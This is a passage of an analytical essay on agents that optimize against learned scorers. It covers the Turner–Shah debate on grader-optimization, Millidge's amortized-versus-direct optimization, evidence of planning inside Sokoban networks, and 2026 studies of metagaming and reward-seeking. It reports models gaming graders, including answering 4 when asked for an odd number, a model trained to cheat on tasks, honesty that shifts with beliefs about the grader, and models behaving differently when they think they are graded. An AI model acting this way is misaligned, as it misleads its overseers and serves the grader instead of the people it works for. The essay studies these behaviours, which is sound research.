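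Gladstone and colleagues found signs of exploitation. In language models trained on less data, choosing from ten predictions was sometimes worse than choosing from two, probably because the larger set contained a poor prediction with very low energy. The problem shrank as training data increased. They say that combining the generator and verifier in one model resolves such adversarial problems, but their result supports only the weaker claim that more data reduces them.

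Neither group reports running a different optimizer on the trained energy function. Gladstone and colleagues suggest more advanced samplers and tree search as future work. A hard test would be to search directly for low-energy states that decode to wrong answers, for instance with CEM or with descent from many wrong solutions. High accuracy under the usual descent is weak evidence of how many such states exist.

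The question matters in practice because people may want to reuse these energies. Dai and Du describe adding energies together to combine requirements, for example one that describes plausible robot movements and another that penalizes obstacles. They note that success depends on how accurate the parts are, on their relative scales, and on whether a search can handle the sum. Adding a term to an energy trained by unrolled descent creates a further difficulty, because it changes the slope at every step and the descent can then move into states that training never corrected.

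## What the contrast implies for agents that plan

The robot planners in the earlier experiments searched over short sequences of movements. If an agent plans freely in the real world, a plan that misleads its scorer could do far more damage. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that some common designs for such agents make them look for those plans.

### Turner's argument

He criticizes a design in which an actor proposes plans and what he calls a *grader* scores them. Suppose the designers want diamonds, so they build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce and train the actor to seek high grades. If the training works, the actor pursues diamonds only as a way to get a high grade. A plan that exploits the grader's errors serves that goal just as well if it gets the same grade, and better if it gets a higher one.

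An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 50 steps has 10^50 possible plans. Turner thinks some of these will fool any grader that people can realistically build. Even if the grader were a group of people who could think about each plan for 5,000 years, he expects that some long sequence of actions would confuse them into giving it an enormous grade. If the grader instead counts the diamonds predicted to exist in 100 years, the highest-graded plan might produce diamonds that last only briefly, or exploit a mistake in the prediction.

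Simpler goals don't seem to help, since Turner expects the same trouble with planting flowers or petting dogs. He concludes that the difficulty comes from the design and not from the complexity of human values. He also doubts that making the grader smarter would solve the problem. Checking a plan is usually easier than devising one, but it may not be when the actor devised the plan to fool the grader. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter. He therefore advises against building agents whose main goal is a high grade.

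This doesn't rule out every use of a grader. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a "grader-optimizer" in Turner's sense, because their goal is a good day. Turner also doesn't object in principle to using grades as rewards during training.

In experiments on learned scorers, badly overrated inputs seem to be common, as the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers suggests, but searches don't always find them. Even after 30 rounds of search, several of the robot planners failed on few of the problems they had solved earlier. Turner, however, assumes a much stronger search than any of these.

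### An agent that values the outcome itself

Turner imagines a mother who could make her son care either about working hard or about her evaluation of how hard he works. A son who cares about her evaluation notices flaws in her judgement as he gets smarter. For example, she has a crush on his gym teacher and gives higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher. The son starts making plans that exploit such flaws, which he would have no reason to do if he cared about working hard.

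In Turner's account, a value is a collection of learned influences on decisions. A person who values candy has thousands of small habits, such as reaching for it when they see it, and losing one hardly matters. The person may have no internal score for how well a plan satisfies the value, and so nothing to maximize. Their values guide the search for plans instead of serving as its target.

An agent that can reason about its own thinking also has a motive to avoid misleading itself. Suppose ordinary planning finds a way to make 100 diamonds. Searching through billions of plans would find one rated at 1,000, but with a 95% chance that the rating is wrong and the plan makes none. The wider search would yield 50 diamonds on average, so an agent that wants diamonds won't run it, but one that wants a high rating will.

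This protection depends on the agent's estimate of its own errors. If the agent wrongly estimated the chance of an error at 80%, it would expect 200 diamonds and run the search. Turner accepts that no agent can avoid such mistakes entirely, but he expects them to be much milder when the agent isn't trying to make them.

### Wrong values and wrong graders

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Turner had compared a flawed grader with values that were already right. Any capable agent's plans are strongly selected for something. If people reward the agent for the wrong things in training, it will learn the wrong values, and its plans will be selected to serve them. For example, they might reward the agent for making diamonds when it had only made pictures of them. Or the agent might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, and later fill the universe with quartz.

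The earlier inequality for learned scorers also applies here, whether the score comes from a separate grader or from the agent's own values. If the agent chooses the plan it values most and that plan is not the best one for people, it must have overrated that plan relative to the best one.

Agents do learn wrong values in practice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent earned rewards for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

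Turner answered that his agent doesn't search for the plan that it values most, so it needn't end up with one that it badly overrates. He also distinguished having different values from searching for options that those values rate differently. For example, a child who likes mocha isn't looking for drinks that they rate higher than their latte-loving parent does. But he granted that an AI with sufficiently different values, such as one that wants paperclips, would produce plans that are systematically bad for people.

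His other answer is that the grader design adds a difficulty. Even if the grader truly cares about diamonds and the actor pursues high grades perfectly, the actor may not make diamonds, whereas an agent that cares about diamonds itself does.

Shah doubted that this extra difficulty is large. To avoid rewarding pictures of diamonds by mistake, trainers have to understand what the agent did and why, and a good grader needs mostly that same understanding. The grader doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the actor can't find and exploit its remaining errors. It could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and reject any plan that would make the actor much smarter without improving the grader.

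Turner and Shah each make a point that the other doesn't fully answer. Turner's agent has less reason to look for errors in its own judgement, but this doesn't correct errors in what it values. Shah's grader would work if it existed, but the learned scorers tested so far have become more robust only to particular attacks. According to Turner's summary of the exchange, both thought it was hard to give an agent good values, and they disagreed mainly about how much harder the grader design is.

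### Where the plans come from

Turner pointed out that people usually consider about three plans, not billions. Shah replied that this alone is no protection, because the process that generates those three plans was also selected. Suppose one in a million of a generator's proposals is a harmful plan that the agent overrates. The chance that three proposals include at least one such plan is then about three in a million. If training has rewarded such plans until they make up 30% of proposals, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

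Shah considered several ways a short list of plans might be safe. Plans similar to ones people have already tried would be safer for a while, but eventually people will want new ones. If nothing selects the plans strongly, the agent probably isn't very capable.

Turner's sketch of a program for his alternative illustrates the disagreement. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. A generative model suggests five changes, and the agent predicts the consequences of each. The agent accepts a change if the part of it that values diamonds responds more strongly to the predicted result, and it continues until no suggestion helps. Shah said the program looked like an ordinary optimizer working against a grader.

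Turner attributed the difference to the generator, the part of the agent that proposes plans. An agent rewarded for high grades would learn to propose plans such as studying how the grader works, while one rewarded for diamonds would learn to propose better ways of making diamonds. The diamond-making agent can also plan what to think about next and avoid lines of thought it expects to be misleading.

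Shah is right about the mechanism. The loop keeps any change that raises a learned score, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they evolved meaningless images that a classifier labelled with confidence. But their changes were random, whereas a good generator might rarely suggest anything that the agent badly overrates. The safety of Turner's design therefore depends on the generator, and the sketch doesn't include a method for training a safe one.

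Another commenter noted that humans, who presumably resemble Turner's alternative, sometimes invent destructive ideologies while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might do so at least as often. Turner said the point made him think dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed, but didn't affect his case against optimizing for grades.

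### Millidge's claim about safety

Beren Millidge drew related conclusions from his distinction between direct and amortized optimization. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in ways completely unlike its earlier behaviour, so its safety depends almost entirely on its objective. An amortized system generalizes from its training data, so he expects its behaviour to stay closer to what people have already seen. If dangerous solutions are rare in the data, fitting the data better should make the system safer, and the main remaining risk is faulty generalization. He also thinks sudden jumps in ability are less likely in amortized systems.

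One objection is that a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data by trying things out. More computation allows more attempts, and the agent may find the same unwanted solutions that a direct search would have found, then learn to repeat them. The image generators that learned to make pure red pictures or plain backgrounds show that this can happen without any search at inference. Another objection is that researchers can predict how a network's performance on familiar data improves with scale, but they can't infer much from this about its behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

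Capable systems also tend to combine the two approaches. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, uses trained networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a tree search to choose a move. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a mostly amortized mixture, and he regards step-by-step reasoning in language models as a basic form of direct optimization.

An agent that chooses among proposals from an amortized network may lose the safety the network has on its own. Choosing the best of four proposals makes any one proposal at most four times as likely. But an agent that does this at each of 20 steps can make a whole sequence of actions up to 4^20, or about a trillion, times as likely. It can therefore take a course of action that the network alone would almost never have produced.

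### Three separate questions

The debate is easier to follow if one asks separately whether a system has a separate scorer, whether it searches for answers that raise a score, and whether a trained network has learned to carry out such a search internally. For systems built by hand, the design settles the first two:

| System | Separate scorer at inference | Explicit search against a score |
|---|---|---|
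| Planner with a learned world model | Yes | Yes |
| Tiny Recursive Model, one run | Halting head present but not used to change the answer | No |
| Tiny Recursive Model, best of 100 runs | Halting head | Yes |
| Energy-Based Reasoners | No, the energy also produces the answer | Yes |
| Image generator fine-tuned on a reward model | No, only in training | No |

Turner's warning mainly concerns systems that search against a score, while Shah's reply about wrong values applies to every row. Millidge's case for amortized systems would weaken considerably if the networks in those systems had learned to search internally, because an apparently amortized system would then contain a direct optimizer.

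Millidge thought this was unlikely to happen within a single pass through a current network, which has a fixed number of layers and can't easily branch or repeat steps. He saw more risk across several passes, for example when a language model writes text and then reads it back. Commenters replied that nobody knows what architecture a search requires. His argument is also weaker for refiners, because they repeat the same computation by design.

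### Evidence of search inside a network

Some of the best evidence comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent trained without a world model or built-in search. The researchers could use the network's internal state to decode a plan for how the agent and the boxes would move. These plans formed in a way that suggested a search, and the agent sometimes seemed to consider variations on its plan.

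Decoding a plan from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that earlier decoders for a Sokoban network relied partly on activations that merely correlated with the plan. It identifies channels that represent the path and also act somewhat like estimates of each action's value. The paper concludes that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning.

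These internal values differ from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a 40-step solution earns 2 points less than a 20-step one, but the path channels don't represent a plan's length. This mismatch is harmless, but it is the kind Shah worried about. It doesn't show that the network exploits errors in its own evaluations. Showing that would require finding bad plans that the channels overrate and that the network chooses more often when it has more time to compute.

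The symmetry test for refiners wouldn't settle whether a network searches, because a network can compare several plans without following the gradient of any single function. More direct evidence would be that the network represents several candidate plans at once, evaluates each one, and changes its choice predictably when researchers alter one of the evaluations.

Behaviour can provide weaker evidence. *When is reward ever the optimization target* discusses networks that choose between options after the rewards are swapped. A simple network needs more training to learn the new rewards. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input can switch after about five failures, even with frozen weights, which shows that it has learned to respond to rewards. But a fixed rule, such as "switch after five failures", would produce the same behaviour without any search.

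### Do language models optimize for their graders?

Training might also produce agents that aim for high grades, even if nobody intended it. Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning wouldn't normally do this, partly because an agent would form other goals before it learned what reward was. He withdrew that argument in 2025 because language models have already learned about rewards when reinforcement learning begins. He still predicted that training wouldn't spontaneously produce an agent that reliably prefers reward to completing its task and tries to influence the reward signal itself.

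*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies models' reasoning about grading and oversight, which it calls metagaming. OpenAI reports that this reasoning increased in o3 and newer models during some reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

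Such reasoning is an unreliable measure of motives. As *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out, a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs and measured the effect on behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style f and that another authority, such as the developer D, prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

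grader gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, D opposes it) − rate of f (D prefers f, grader opposes it)

If the copies use the style 70% and 40% of the time, for example, the gap is 30 percentage points. Using two copies helps rule out the explanation that the documents just made one style more prominent, since both copies read about both styles.

Across several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of o3, without safety training, the grader gap grew while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then could complete its task only by using it.

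To check the method, the team applied it to models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks. On one coding style, this version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model, which had internalized cheating less strongly, changed much less.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks a grader wants. It is weaker evidence for the agent in Turner's argument, because following a grader's stated preference is much easier than searching for plans that fool it. The experiment also doesn't test Turner's 2025 prediction, which requires attempts to influence the reward signal.

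The motive is also uncertain, because the method doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. In a 2026 discussion, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptic argues that a model that always sought reward would be less trustworthy than models seem in everyday use. Someone replies that the broader claim, that models don't robustly seek goals or rewards, is empirically wrong. Both observations could be right if models pursue grades mainly when they think someone is grading them.

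Internal measurements could help test this. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of a model's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. But a model can be aware of a grader without being motivated by it, and neither result shows a model comparing possible actions by their predicted grades. Researchers could look for such predictions inside a model, change them without changing its beliefs about what the user wants, and see whether it chooses a different action.
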